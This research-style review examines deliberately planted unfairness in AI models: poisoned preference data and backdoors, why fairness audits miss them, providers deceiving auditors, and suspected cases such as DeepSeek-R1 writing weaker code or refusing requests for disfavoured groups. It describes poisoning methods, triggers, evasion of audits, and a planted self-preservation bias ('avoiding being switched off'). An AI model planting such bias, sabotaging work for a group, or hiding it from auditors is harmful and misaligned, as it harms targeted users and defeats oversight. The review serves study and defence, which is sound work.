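Hahm and colleagues used the comparisons in three ways. The first two, DPO and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), train the chatbot. PPO is a common way to do this with a reward model. The third, best-of-N sampling, leaves the chatbot unchanged. The chatbot writes N answers, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The table gives the share of answers that contained the word.

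| Link between bias and quality | Method | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | PPO | 0.194 | 1.00 |
| Strong | DPO | 0.194 | 1.00 |
| Strong | Best of 16 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Weak | Best of 16 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Negligible | Best of 16 | not given | no increase |

The last two rows are the best evidence that the link causes the effect. The bias tripled even when biased answers were only slightly better, but did not grow when they were no better. The trigger, a common phrase, was unnecessary. In a model with the link but no trigger, picking the best of 16 answers raised the share from 0.45 to 0.97.

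Hahm and colleagues repeated the best-of-N test with nine other biases: sexism, populism, militarism, promotion of Tesla, Coca-Cola and Nike, and three tendencies such as avoiding being switched off. All nine grew. Sexism here meant claiming that women are superior to men. Only the winner showed this bias in 39.7% of pairs, and only the loser in 1.1%. They did not run PPO or DPO on any of the nine, so the rise to 1.00 was shown only for the word "AI".

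Two further tests help show where the bias comes from. Hahm and colleagues replaced their reward model with four others that did not favour "AI", and best-of-N sampling still favoured the biased answers because those answers were better. They also used the biased comparisons to train two models that had no built-in link. With PPO, the share of answers containing "AI" rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. Biased comparisons can therefore affect a clean model, but far less than they affect a model prepared for the attack. The most plausible attacker is therefore someone who publishes a model for others to train further.

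Hahm and colleagues tried three reward models designed to ignore misleading features, but none solved the problem. With PPO, one let the bias reach 1.00. The other two held it to 0.59 and 0.67, but GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers to the original's only 64% and 70% of the time, compared with over 90% for the first. Collecting fresh comparisons and retraining five times slowed the bias but also lowered answer quality.

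### Would it work against a group?

Most of these attacks planted longer answers, brand names, a keyword or false facts. Abbas and colleagues write that tampering with feedback can introduce subtle biases that standard evaluations miss, but their examples, RankPoison and PoisonBench, did not measure how a model treats different groups.

The sexism test by Hahm and colleagues measured what the model wrote about women and men, not whether women and men who asked for help got different answers. A model could flatter women in every reply and still give everyone the same advice.

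The other is *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* by Entezami and Naseh (2025). They imagined a dishonest provider of training software that looks for comparisons involving hate speech about gender, race, origin, sexuality, religion or age, and reverses their labels. A quarter of the 6,192 comparisons in one dataset involved such speech. Reversing all of those labels lowered the accuracy of one small reward model from 65.7% to 59.1% and another from 66.7% to 63.4%.

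Chatbots trained with the corrupted reward models generally wrote answers that an uncorrupted reward model scored lower. But Entezami and Naseh combined the results for all six categories and gave none for any single group, so it is unclear whether any group fared worse than the others. Their chatbots were versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019, and the largest had 762 million weights.

A proper experiment would need to test the reward model and the chatbot separately. For the reward model, comparing the average scores of answers to two groups would be a mistake. The Bradley–Terry loss uses only differences between answers to the same request, so adding 5 points to every answer to one group's requests would change nothing in training. A researcher should instead take one helpful answer and one curt answer, attach both to matched requests from each group, and count how often the reward model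 prefers the curt one. As with the toxicity scores for the two dialects, subtracting the honest model's gap leaves the part that the attack caused:

planted effect = (C_t − C_o) after poisoning − (C_t − C_o) after honest training,

where C_t and C_o are the rates for the target group and everyone else. If the rates were 30% and 12% after poisoning, and 14% and 10% after honest training, the planted effect would be 18 − 4 = 14 percentage points.

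Reward models pick up biases even without an attacker. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) had reward models choose between answers in mainstream English and between the same answers in African American Language, and found that the change of dialect sometimes reversed the choice. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested preference models on pairs of answers built to isolate particular features, and found that the models disagreed with the majority of human raters in 39.4% of evaluations.

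A change in the reward model might not reach the chatbot's answers. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) used DPO with 10% poisoned comparisons to plant a negative view of AI, but the preference the models learned carried over only partly to the text they wrote. The experiment would therefore also have to measure outcomes that matter to users, such as how often the chatbot refuses a request, how useful its advice is, or whom it recommends for a job. *Aligning to What?* (2025) has already tracked employment bias in models after preference training, though without an attacker.

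Two more comparisons would show whether the attack had singled out its target. The first would compare the model's treatment of the target group with its treatment of similar groups that the attacker did not choose. The second would compare the attacked model with one trained on the same number of randomly reversed labels, to separate the effect of the attacker's choices from the damage that careless annotation would do.

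## Why do aggregate fairness audits miss these attacks?

Auditors rarely have an honestly trained version of a model to compare it with. They usually have only the finished model, a set of test cases and perhaps a record of each person's sex or race. An aggregate audit averages the model's results over everyone or over a few broad groups, and a large gap between the targeted group and others can leave those averages almost unchanged.

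### A small group barely moves the average

Suppose an attack lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points for a group that makes up 2% of the people tested, and changes nothing for anybody else. Overall accuracy falls by

0.02 × 30 = 0.6 points.

Chance alone produces differences of that size. If an operator tests two equally good versions of a model, each right 90% of the time, on separate sets of 5,000 people, the second will score at least 0.6 points lower about one time in six. Testing both versions on the same people would remove much of this noise, but the operator would again need an untampered version.

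Checking average accuracy for broad groups helps only a little. If the target group is all women, and women are half of the people tested, the target group makes up 4% of the women, and average accuracy for women falls by 1.2 points. That drop is smaller than the 2.67-point gap already present in the comment filter that Xue and colleagues trained without any poison.

### Fair to each group but not to combinations of groups

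An audit can also miss a gap that affects a large part of the population. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a population split evenly by race and by sex, with the two unrelated. In the example, a model approves every Black man and every white woman, and nobody else.

| Approval rate | Men | Women | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
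| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Half of all men are Black and half are white, so the approval rate for men is ½ × 100% + ½ × 0% = 50%. The same calculation gives 50% for women, for Black people and for white people. An audit that checked race and sex separately would find perfect demographic parity. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering and note that it can be deliberate or accidental.

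If half the people in each combination were qualified, this model would be right only half the time, and a plain accuracy test would expose it. The example therefore isn't a realistic picture of a hidden attack, but it does prove that parity for broad groups doesn't guarantee parity for combinations of them. Kearns and colleagues also found violations of this kind in models trained on real data with standard methods.

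This problem predates machine learning. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) cites *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, in which five Black women sued over the company's seniority system. The court would not let them sue as Black women, only as women or as Black people, partly because the judge worried that allowing it could lead to many more protected classes.

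With d yes-or-no attributes, there are 2^d combinations, which is 1,024 for ten attributes and more than a million for twenty. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding a harmed group among so many is equivalent to a problem in learning theory called weak agnostic learning. That problem is to find a rule that predicts a set of answers slightly better than guessing, when there may be no rule that predicts them perfectly.

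Suppose a model approves half of all applicants but only 20% of a group that makes up 2% of them. A rule that uses only demographic details, predicting "rejected" for members of that group and "approved" for everyone else, would match the model's decisions 51.2% of the time, compared with 50% for always giving the same prediction. Each possible group has its own rule, and the auditor has to find the one that is 1.2 points more accurate. Under standard assumptions about computing, no efficient method can do this for every dataset, even if each group is defined only by a list of attributes that its members share.

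Shortcuts for finding harmed groups often work in practice. Kearns and colleagues, for example, used ordinary regression to search a dataset with 18 protected attributes. But Hsu and colleagues point out that these shortcuts have no guarantee, so a search that finds nothing doesn't show that the model is fair. They also proved, given a common assumption from cryptography, that the search generally doesn't get easier when the attributes follow a bell curve and each group is defined by a cut-off on a weighted sum of them. They found an efficient method for cut-offs that pass through the average, but each of those groups contains half the population, so the method is little use for detecting an attack on 2% of it.

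These proofs concern the worst case, and an auditor with a short list of attributes can still check every full combination of them. Twelve yes-or-no attributes give 4,096 combinations, which a computer can check in moments. The more immediate problem is that many of those combinations will contain very few people.

Kearns and colleagues allow for this in their definition of fairness. They multiply the difference between a group's approval rate and the overall rate by the group's share of the population, and require the result to stay below a tolerance γ:

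share × gap ≤ γ

Weighted by group size, a 30-point gap for a 2% group counts as only 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.006, so an audit with a threshold of γ = 0.01 would pass the model in the example above. The weighting is statistically justified because estimates for small groups are unreliable, but it again dilutes the gap, even in an audit designed to look at subgroups.

### Too few people to tell

How many people does a subgroup audit need? To tell two error rates p₁ and p₂ apart, the usual approximation for the number of cases in each group is

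n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The value 1.96 sets the significance level, the chance of a false alarm when the rates are equal, at 5%. The value 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting the difference if it is real, at 80%. For false negative rates of 20% and 30%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290.

Those 290 must all be positive cases, such as patients who really have the disease, because the false negative rate says nothing about anybody else. As Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, stress, the number that matters is the count of positive cases in the smaller group, and not the group's total size. If the group is 2% of the test set and a fifth of its members are positive, the auditor needs

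290 / (0.02 × 0.2) = 72,500 test cases.

This estimate is somewhat pessimistic, because a test set that large contains thousands of positive cases from outside the group. Those are enough to measure the rate outside the group almost exactly, so about 170 positive cases from the group would be enough. That still requires some 42,000 test cases, and Kulkarni and colleagues had fewer than 6,000 test images in the chest X-ray study. An auditor who already suspected a particular group could collect extra cases from it, but an auditor who doesn't know which group to suspect has to do this for every group.

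Checking every combination also produces false alarms. If an auditor tests 1,024 combinations at the 5% significance level, about 50 will look unfair even if the model is perfectly fair. A threshold strict enough to prevent this raises the number of positive cases needed per group from 290 to about 890.

*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) shows that subgroup results can be misleading without a baseline. Tomar applied several methods for reducing bias to models trained on US census data. In 69.9% of the cases where a method narrowed the gap by race or by sex, either the gap across combinations of the two widened or the worst-treated combination lost accuracy. The same test gave 55.0% when Tomar compared pairs of ordinary models trained with different random seeds, so the 69.9% figure alone is not good evidence of widespread gerrymandering.

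In *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a statistical test confirmed a planted 15-point gap in about 9% of runs when the subgroup had 5 people and in about 95% when it had 120. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) points out that for very small groups, even the largest possible gap may not be statistically significant. For example, if a model rejects half of all applicants, it will reject all four members of a group by chance 6.25% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold for significance.

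Auditors often leave small groups out. Tomar's audit dropped any combination of attributes with fewer than 25 people in the test data, and Kulkarni and colleagues left out patients over 80. This is sound statistics, but it means the audit would not check those groups for an attack. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends that auditors describe these groups as unresolved rather than fair. They could then collect more data, merge groups, or examine how the model reaches its decisions.

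Roy and colleagues say an audit can find nothing for three reasons: the gap doesn't exist, the audit checked the wrong features, or the group was too small. The printed result looks the same in all three cases. They tested this on invented patients, so they knew the true cause of every gap. A diagnostic tool correctly identified the cause in all 144 controlled cases. When they gave it the wrong list of features, it missed all 48 gaps that came from the model and gave no warning.

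### When nobody knows who belongs to the group

All these calculations require the auditor to know each person's group. According to Tomar, most institutions that run audits lack complete demographic data, because they never collected it, people declined to give it or the records are inconsistent. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2024) reports that many online platforms choose not to ask for such data at sign-up, partly for privacy. Outside auditors of advertising systems have therefore often relied on public voter records, some of which list race.

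If the records show group membership for only a random half of the people, the audit needs 145,000 test cases instead of 72,500. Guessing the missing memberships causes a different problem. Suppose a program recognises 90% of the members of a 2% group and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. Because there are so many more non-members, only 48% of the people it flags belong to the group. If the program's mistakes are unrelated to the model's decisions, a true gap of 30 points will appear to be about 14.

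Tomar also tested how much missing labels affect an audit's advice on which bias-reduction method to use. Hiding some or all of the labels changed the recommendation in 37.3% of comparisons, while rerunning the audit with complete labels and a different random seed changed it in 53.8%. This is reassuring about the advice, but Tomar hid the labels only from the methods and still used them to measure the gaps. The result is therefore little evidence of whether an auditor without labels would notice an attack.

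Kulkarni and colleagues note that models can predict patients' demographics from medical images, so an attacker could single out a group even in a dataset that has no demographic column.

### Test data without the trigger

Neither a larger test set nor a finer division into groups will expose a backdoor if the trigger never appears. If a share q of ordinary inputs contains the trigger, the chance that a random sample of n inputs includes at least one is

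1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If a trigger appears in 1 in 10,000 inputs, an auditor needs about 30,000 inputs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the backdoor works only on a group that makes up 2% of inputs, and the trigger is equally common inside and outside the group, the auditor needs about 1.5 million inputs to have the same chance of seeing the trigger in an input from that group.

Even then, the auditor would probably notice nothing. Those 1.5 million inputs include about 30,000 from the target group, and one extra wrong answer among 30,000 looks like an ordinary mistake. If the trigger is artificial and nobody has inserted it yet, a random sample of any size will miss it.

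### Which audit can see which attack?

The table shows whether each kind of audit can reveal each attack, assuming that the provider answers honestly. The last column also assumes that the auditor knows or has guessed the trigger, which is itself hard to do.

| Attack | Overall accuracy | Broad groups | Narrow subgroups | Triggered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels for a broad group | Sometimes | Yes, with a suitable measure | Yes, with a suitable measure | No trigger to test |
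| Poison aimed at a narrow group | Rarely | Rarely | Yes, if the audit lists the group and has enough members | No trigger to test |
| Ordinary backdoor | No | No | No | Shows the fault, often with little gap |
| Group-conditional backdoor, artificial trigger | No | No | No | Yes, if the auditor separates the groups |
| Group-conditional backdoor, everyday trigger | Only if the trigger is common | Only if the trigger is common | Only if the trigger is common in the group | Yes, if the auditor separates the groups |

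Researchers who call an attack undetectable usually mean that it passes one of these audits. For the chest X-ray attacks, "undetectable" meant only that they passed the test of overall performance, so the term is too strong.

Fairness audits can also miss attacks that use no trigger. Xue and colleagues say that fairness tests readily detect these earlier attacks, among which they include the subpopulation attacks of Jagielski and colleagues. This is true of an attack on women as a whole. But an audit of Jagielski and colleagues' face classifier by sex alone would have averaged the damage to people over 60 recorded as Latino or Middle Eastern with the results for everyone else of the same sex. Many of the worst-hit groups in their study were clusters with no name, which an audit based on recorded characteristics would not list.

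Xue and colleagues say that their backdoor circumvents existing fairness tests. This is nearly right for tests on ordinary inputs, but not for a test that used the trigger and compared the two groups.

### When the provider may cheat

An auditor can reasonably assume the provider is honest if an outsider poisoned the data, because the provider is also a victim. But a provider that planted the unfairness, or that would rather not pay to remove it, has a reason to mislead the auditor. Researchers have shown in experiments that providers can pass a fairness audit while treating real users differently.

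Most of the theory considers an auditor who can only send inputs to the model and read the answers. In *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022), Yan and Zhang asked for a guarantee they called manipulation-proofness. Under this guarantee, if the provider replaces the model after the audit but keeps every answer the auditor has seen, in case the auditor asks again, the new model's parity gap must still be close to the gap the auditor measured.

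For flexible models, this guarantee is almost out of reach. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, studied models that can produce any pattern of answers. If the auditor has tested a share s of each group, two models that agree on all those people can have parity gaps that differ by as much as

2 − 2s,

on a scale that runs from −1 to 1. Testing a tenth of the population leaves a range of 1.8 out of a possible 2. Only the number of people tested from each group matters, so no clever way of choosing them can beat random sampling.

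Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much worse the gap can always become after an audit of B people. The increase is at least

(N − B) / s_max,

where N is the number of people whose decisions the provider could reverse to widen the gap, and s_max is the size of the larger group. Take two groups of 500 people, with half of each approved. The provider could reject the 250 approved people in one group and approve the 250 rejected people in the other, so N is 500. After an audit of 100 people, the gap can still grow from zero to (500 − 100) / 500, or 80 points.

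A model that exploited all this freedom would decide mainly by group, so few businesses could use it. With ordinary models, Verma and colleagues found smaller increases than the formula allows, and these shrank but did not disappear as the audit grew. In the 2024 experiments, a provider had very little freedom with simple linear models on the larger datasets, and much more with flexible models. Godinot and colleagues concluded that regulators need more than the ability to send queries.

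An auditor can also use knowledge that the provider lacks. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) gave the auditor a set of cases with known correct answers. A provider that changes its answers to look fair will usually get more of these cases wrong, so the auditor can detect the change from an unusually high error rate. The auditor has to keep the standard of comparison secret, because the researchers proved that a provider who knows it can always find answers that look both fair and honest. A public dataset therefore gives no protection.

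In experiments on employment records and photographs of celebrities, a provider could still conceal gaps of 10 to 20 points from an audit of 100 cases. When the audit grew to 5,000 cases, the concealable gap fell to zero in the smile-recognition test, because honest models do so well at this task that false answers stand out. In the other three tests, a provider could conceal some unfairness however large the audit became.

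Another approach is to hide from the provider which questions count toward the audit. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, motivate it with a case that Reuters reported in 2025. Regulators in Japan were searching Meta's public library of advertisements for scams. Meta tracked their search terms, ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements it found, instead of filtering out scams systematically. This made the library look cleaner to the regulators than Meta's ordinary controls would have.

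In the proposed audit, the provider has to commit to answers for a large pool of cases. A cryptographic technique called private information retrieval then lets the auditor read some of those answers without revealing which ones. To look fair, a dishonest provider has to falsify answers throughout the pool. The auditor also plants check questions, whose true answers come from another source, such as using the service as an ordinary customer. If a provider falsifies m of n answers, the chance of catching it with k check questions is

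1 − (1 − q · m/n)ᵏ,

where q is here the chance that the provider fails to recognise a check question. The table gives some of the calculated results for 50 check questions and a provider that wants to hide half of its gap.

| Data and groups | Original gap (points) | Smaller group's share | Caught, ordinary audit | Caught, hidden questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 16.4 | 34% | 67.9% | 90.0% |
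| Credit-card customers, marital status | 0.9 | 46% | 8.0% | 15.3% |
| Hateful posts, language | 0.8 | 8% | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Hiding the questions often nearly doubles the chance of catching the provider, but the chance stays tiny for the 8% group. The credit-card data had almost the same original gap, so the size of the smaller group explains most of the difference between those two rows. Changing one answer shifts a small group's average a lot, so a provider needs few false answers to cheat. Godinot and colleagues advise auditors to use large pools and sample the groups evenly, but they acknowledge that the provider still knows the whole pool and can try to falsify answers across it.

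*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) extends this kind of guarantee to many groups at once. Its auditor chooses each question based on earlier answers and compares people from different groups directly. The estimates remain reliable if the provider corrupts each comparison with a probability below one half, but the auditor then needs to ask more questions.

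All these methods check for a difference between what the auditor sees and what users get. A provider that has planted a group-conditional backdoor doesn't need to create that difference, because it can give the auditor the model's real answers, which will be fair unless the auditor's inputs contain the trigger.

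## Has this happened to deployed models?

Critics have claimed that several AI systems in public use were deliberately made to treat a group worse. To call such a case planted unfairness, an investigator has to show that the model treats the group worse than comparable groups, by more than chance would explain. The investigator also has to show that the cause is the model's training or configuration rather than a biased test, and to have evidence that somebody intended the unfair treatment.

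Intent is the hardest thing to establish. The evidence usually has to come from outside the model, such as an admission, an internal document or a log of who changed the data. Poisoned data can sometimes be evidence of intent too, for instance if one contributor's labels are wrong only for one group.

### DeepSeek's code for Tibet

The best-known suspected case is DeepSeek-R1, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The evidence comes from *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), in which the American security firm CrowdStrike examined whether the model writes less secure programs for people the Chinese government disapproves of.

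The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and varied only the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request, by adding phrases such as "for a financial institution" or "based in Tibet". They tested 121 versions of the prompt and sent each task five times with each version, which gave 250 requests per version and 30,250 per model. Another language model rated the security of each answer from 1 to 5. A person also rated 85 of the answers, and measured against those ratings, the model was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

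CrowdStrike's report gives few figures. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes some others that CrowdStrike gave the Washington Post two months before the report.

| Whom or what the code was for | Answers with flaws |
|---|---|
| Nobody named | 19% |
| An industrial control system | 22.8% |
| An industrial control system in Tibet | 27.2% |
| An industrial control system run by Islamic State | 42.1% |

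CrowdStrike reports an increase of almost 50%, from 19% to 27.2%. But the Tibet prompt also mentioned an industrial control system, which alone seems to account for nearly half of the rise. If the two sets of figures come from the same tests, mentioning Tibet added 4.4 percentage points. With 250 answers per prompt, chance would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time. A task-by-task comparison would be more precise, but CrowdStrike didn't publish one.

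Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, published by the national security site Lawfare, suspected that CrowdStrike had picked out its worst results. The Tibet figure covers one very specific scenario, and he assumed that the unpublished rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong and other Tibetan customers were lower. CrowdStrike does state that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, made code significantly less secure. It could answer the objection by publishing an average over all its responses to prompts that mention Tibet, which would be much stronger evidence than one scenario. It should already have about 3,000 of these responses, because its list of phrases suggests that it combined Tibet with 12 options for describing the customer, one of which was no description.

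The comparison with other models is also incomplete. When the prompt had no added phrases, DeepSeek-R1's code was about as secure as its rivals'. One rival, a Western open model, produced flawed code 16% of the time. But CrowdStrike gives no figures for how the Western models' code changed when the prompt mentioned Tibet, so readers can't tell whether it got worse too. CrowdStrike did find similar and often stronger effects in a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. This suggests the bias can pass from one model to another through training data.

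In a follow-up test, CrowdStrike asked R1 for a complete web application for a Uyghur community. The application had working sign-up and administration pages but never checked who was logged in, so anybody could open the administration panel and read users' data. CrowdStrike found severe flaws every time it repeated the request. A similar site for football fans had far milder flaws. This result is more striking than the Tibet figure, though CrowdStrike doesn't say how many times it repeated the request, and the prompt combined several sensitive phrases.

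### Refusals for Falun Gong

R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. In some of these cases, R1 drafted a detailed plan for the program in the reasoning it writes before answering, then replied only that it couldn't help. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights without DeepSeek's app or any outside filter, so the refusals must come from the weights.

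The refusals come closer to planted unfairness than the insecure code does, because they single out one group, they result from training, and someone could plausibly have wanted them. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek may have added training steps to comply. But a company that trains a model to avoid praising Falun Gong doesn't necessarily intend it to refuse to write a login page for the group's members.

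CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggested emergent misalignment instead, in which training a model on something narrow causes bad behaviour elsewhere. If R1 learned to associate "Uyghurs" or "Falun Gong" with bad things, those words might make all its work worse, including its code. The Islamic State result fits this explanation, because almost any training text would describe the group very negatively, and prompts mentioning it had the highest flaw rate.

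The experts who spoke to the Washington Post, one of them from CrowdStrike, offered three possible explanations: deliberate sabotage on government orders, training data that contains poor or tampered code from places like Tibet, and a model that gives rebels bad code without being instructed to. DeepSeek had not responded to the Post's request for comment, according to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, treated the findings as a sign that Chinese models pose a threat of espionage and hostile influence. Nobody has published a document, an admission or a sample of training data that would show sabotage.

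### Did anyone reproduce it?

Gerson Kroiz's *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code* describes a failed replication. He and a colleague tested two of CrowdStrike's phrases and a control on 20 tasks, five times each. They tried the same 1-to-5 rating, then a yes-or-no question about a specific flaw. They then ran a separate set of 282 prompts and checked the resulting code with a conventional scanner. They found no noticeable difference between the phrases and the control in any of these tests. On a set of software-repair problems, R1 began to refuse only when the prompt linked the customer to a "Falun Gong terrorist group".

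This is weaker evidence against CrowdStrike than it looks. Reliably telling a rate of 19% from one of 27.2% takes about 410 answers per prompt, by the formula for subgroup audits given earlier, and the first of these tests had 100. In one test the judge rated 85% of the code vulnerable even without a sensitive phrase, which left little room for the phrase to raise that rate. Kroiz also warned that CrowdStrike had left out details of its method and that neither he nor his colleague had a background in security.

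Two companies reported related effects in newer models in 2026. Booz Allen (2026), a consulting firm that works for the US government, announced that three of four Chinese models wrote significantly more vulnerable code when the user appeared to work for that government. According to the technical appendix to *What's in America's Code?*, vulnerabilities rose by 130% in one model but by only 20% and 5% in the other two. The American model in the test, Claude Opus 4.6, showed no such rise. Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of the study's 3,389 runs for vulnerabilities, an average of fewer than eight for each combination of the five models and 27 customer descriptions.

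Booz Allen also asked the models for tools that US agencies might use against China, and for matching tools aimed at Russia. It writes that the Chinese models refused the China version "in all cases" and built the Russia version, although its chart shows no average refusal rate above 80%. The matched pairs are a good design, because a model that avoided military work in general would refuse both. But they show selective refusal, not sabotage. In one case, MiniMax M2.5 cited a rule against military assistance in its reasoning, then wrote the program anyway with more bugs than usual, although the rule didn't call for bad code.

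*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) identifies the model with the 130% rise as Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. Luria's company, Hirundo, had a version of that model build the same web service for different customers, 190 times for each named customer, and attacked the finished services with ready-made exploits. This is a better test than having another model judge the services. At least one attack succeeded against 70% of the services built for a US defence contractor and 59% of those built for a Chinese one. Services for a Hong Kong democracy group were 28% more likely than those for a neutral customer to let any user read every other user's private data.

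Hirundo then trained the model to lose its alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and the three gaps it had highlighted were no longer significant. But Hirundo sells this kind of repair, and it had chosen this task from 11 because the gap was clearest there. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community, adds details from Hirundo's appendix. In another comparison, the repaired model still wrote significantly weaker code for the US contractor than for a neutral customer, and Hirundo acknowledges that it can't tell from its study whether anybody put the gap there on purpose. Anoni.net had found no independent replication by 1 November 2026.

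Research on other models is another reason to be cautious about single figures. *Identity or Prompt Noise?* (Eren, Barron and colleagues, 2026) analysed 30.7 million programs from seven non-Chinese models, which were given identities that included 112 countries. Country appeared to matter most in 12 of 14 comparisons, but each country had relatively few programs, and small samples produce extreme averages by chance. Once this was corrected for, the typical spread between countries was no larger than if the labels had been shuffled at random. The study didn't measure security, so it doesn't refute CrowdStrike, but CrowdStrike's 121 prompts create the same risk of mistaking an extreme result for a typical one.

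Some real differences arise without anyone planning them. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) told two American models the nationality, gender and experience of the developer they were helping. Compared with a neutral prompt, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 1.5 percentage points fewer problems on average, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B did better for every description. Security flaws showed no consistent pattern. An investigator who suspects a Chinese model should therefore run the same test on models that nobody suspects, to see how large their gaps are.

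### Tay and Grok

In two other incidents, the evidence of a deliberate act is much stronger, but the harm is different. Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after it had posted racist, antisemitic and sexist messages. Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, apologised on the company's blog and blamed a coordinated attack by some users, who had exploited a vulnerability that he didn't explain in detail. News outlets reported that users had got some of the worst messages by telling Tay to repeat their words, a method that doesn't depend on the chatbot learning from users.

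The users who manipulated Tay into producing hateful text clearly meant to make it offensive, but it is less clear whether they wanted to hurt particular groups or to embarrass Microsoft. Nobody measured whether Tay treated Jewish or Black users worse than others when they talked to it.

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked about unrelated things. xAI said that someone, whom it didn't name, had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said the change broke its internal policies, and it promised to publish Grok's prompts and prevent employees from altering them without review.

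According to xAI, someone caused the incident by deliberately changing Grok's configuration. Grok repeated a political claim about white South Africans to everyone, but there is no evidence that it treated any group of users worse than others. The incident also involved no poisoned data, so xAI could fix the problem by restoring the earlier prompt, without retraining the model. It does show that one person inside a company can change what a widely used chatbot tells the public about an ethnic group.

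### People who poison training data

Some people are willing to poison training data. *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a campaign that began in January 2026. Its organisers supply links to computer code corrupted with logic errors and other bugs. Website owners can hide these links in their pages for AI companies' data-collecting programs to follow. One participant told The Register, a technology news site, that the members work for major American AI companies.

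Poison Fountain's stated aim is to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" because its members consider such systems a threat to humanity. They want models to fail for everyone, but someone who wanted a model to fail one group could get different text into training data the same way. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents can plant a simple backdoor, which suggests that such an attack wouldn't always need a large amount of text. It is unknown whether Poison Fountain has damaged any model, since AI companies may filter out its data before training.

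### Is it rare, or does it go unnoticed?

As of early December 2026, no one has publicly confirmed a case of somebody poisoning a deployed model's training data or feedback to make it treat a chosen group worse. Such attacks may be rare, or they may go undetected.

How much the silence proves depends on how likely an attack is to become public. If k attacks have taken place and each has an independent chance d of being discovered and reported, the chance that the public knows of none is

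(1 − d)ᵏ.

Suppose each attack has a 5% chance of leaving a public trace, a figure invented for illustration. Ten attacks would then leave no trace about 60% of the time, and 60 attacks only about 5% of the time. The absence of reports is therefore fair evidence that such attacks are not widespread, but poor evidence that a handful haven't happened.

The chance that an attack would be found and made public, d, is probably low. Most fairness audits would miss a narrow or triggered attack, few companies let outsiders inspect their training data, and a company that discovered poison would have little to gain from announcing it. In November 2026, a joint report from US House committees warned that Chinese models can behave differently "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect" (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), but it didn't identify a poisoned model.

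Rarity still seems the more likely explanation for the lack of known attacks by outsiders. An outsider would need a grudge against a particular group, technical skill and a way into the training data, and someone with a grudge can usually do harm more easily in other ways, such as posting abuse directly. The poisoners who have made themselves known have other goals.

The lack of reported cases is less reassuring about developers and their employees, because they already have access to the model and the records that would reveal their intentions stay inside the company. More than a year after CrowdStrike's first results on DeepSeek-R1, outside researchers still disagree about the size of the gap, and they cannot see the training records that could show whether anyone intended it.

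## How does planning for an adversary differ from planning for accidental misalignment?

A model is misaligned when its training leads it to do something its developers didn't intend. Accidental bias is a familiar form of misalignment, and most fairness tests exist to find it. Someone who deliberately makes a model unfair can read about those tests and design the bias to pass them. Auditors therefore have to reconsider what they test and how much they trust a passing result.

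### Who might attack, and what they could change

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For predictive models, it lists three goals. An availability breakdown stops people from using the system, an integrity violation makes it produce results that suit the attacker, and a privacy compromise exposes its data or design. For chatbots and other generative models, the guide adds misuse, such as getting round a model's safety rules.

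Planted unfairness is an integrity violation. Vassilev and colleagues call targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against", and they include Jagielski and colleagues' attacks on narrow groups in that category. Poisoning that damages a model for everyone is usually easier to detect, because it lowers the model's ordinary performance scores.

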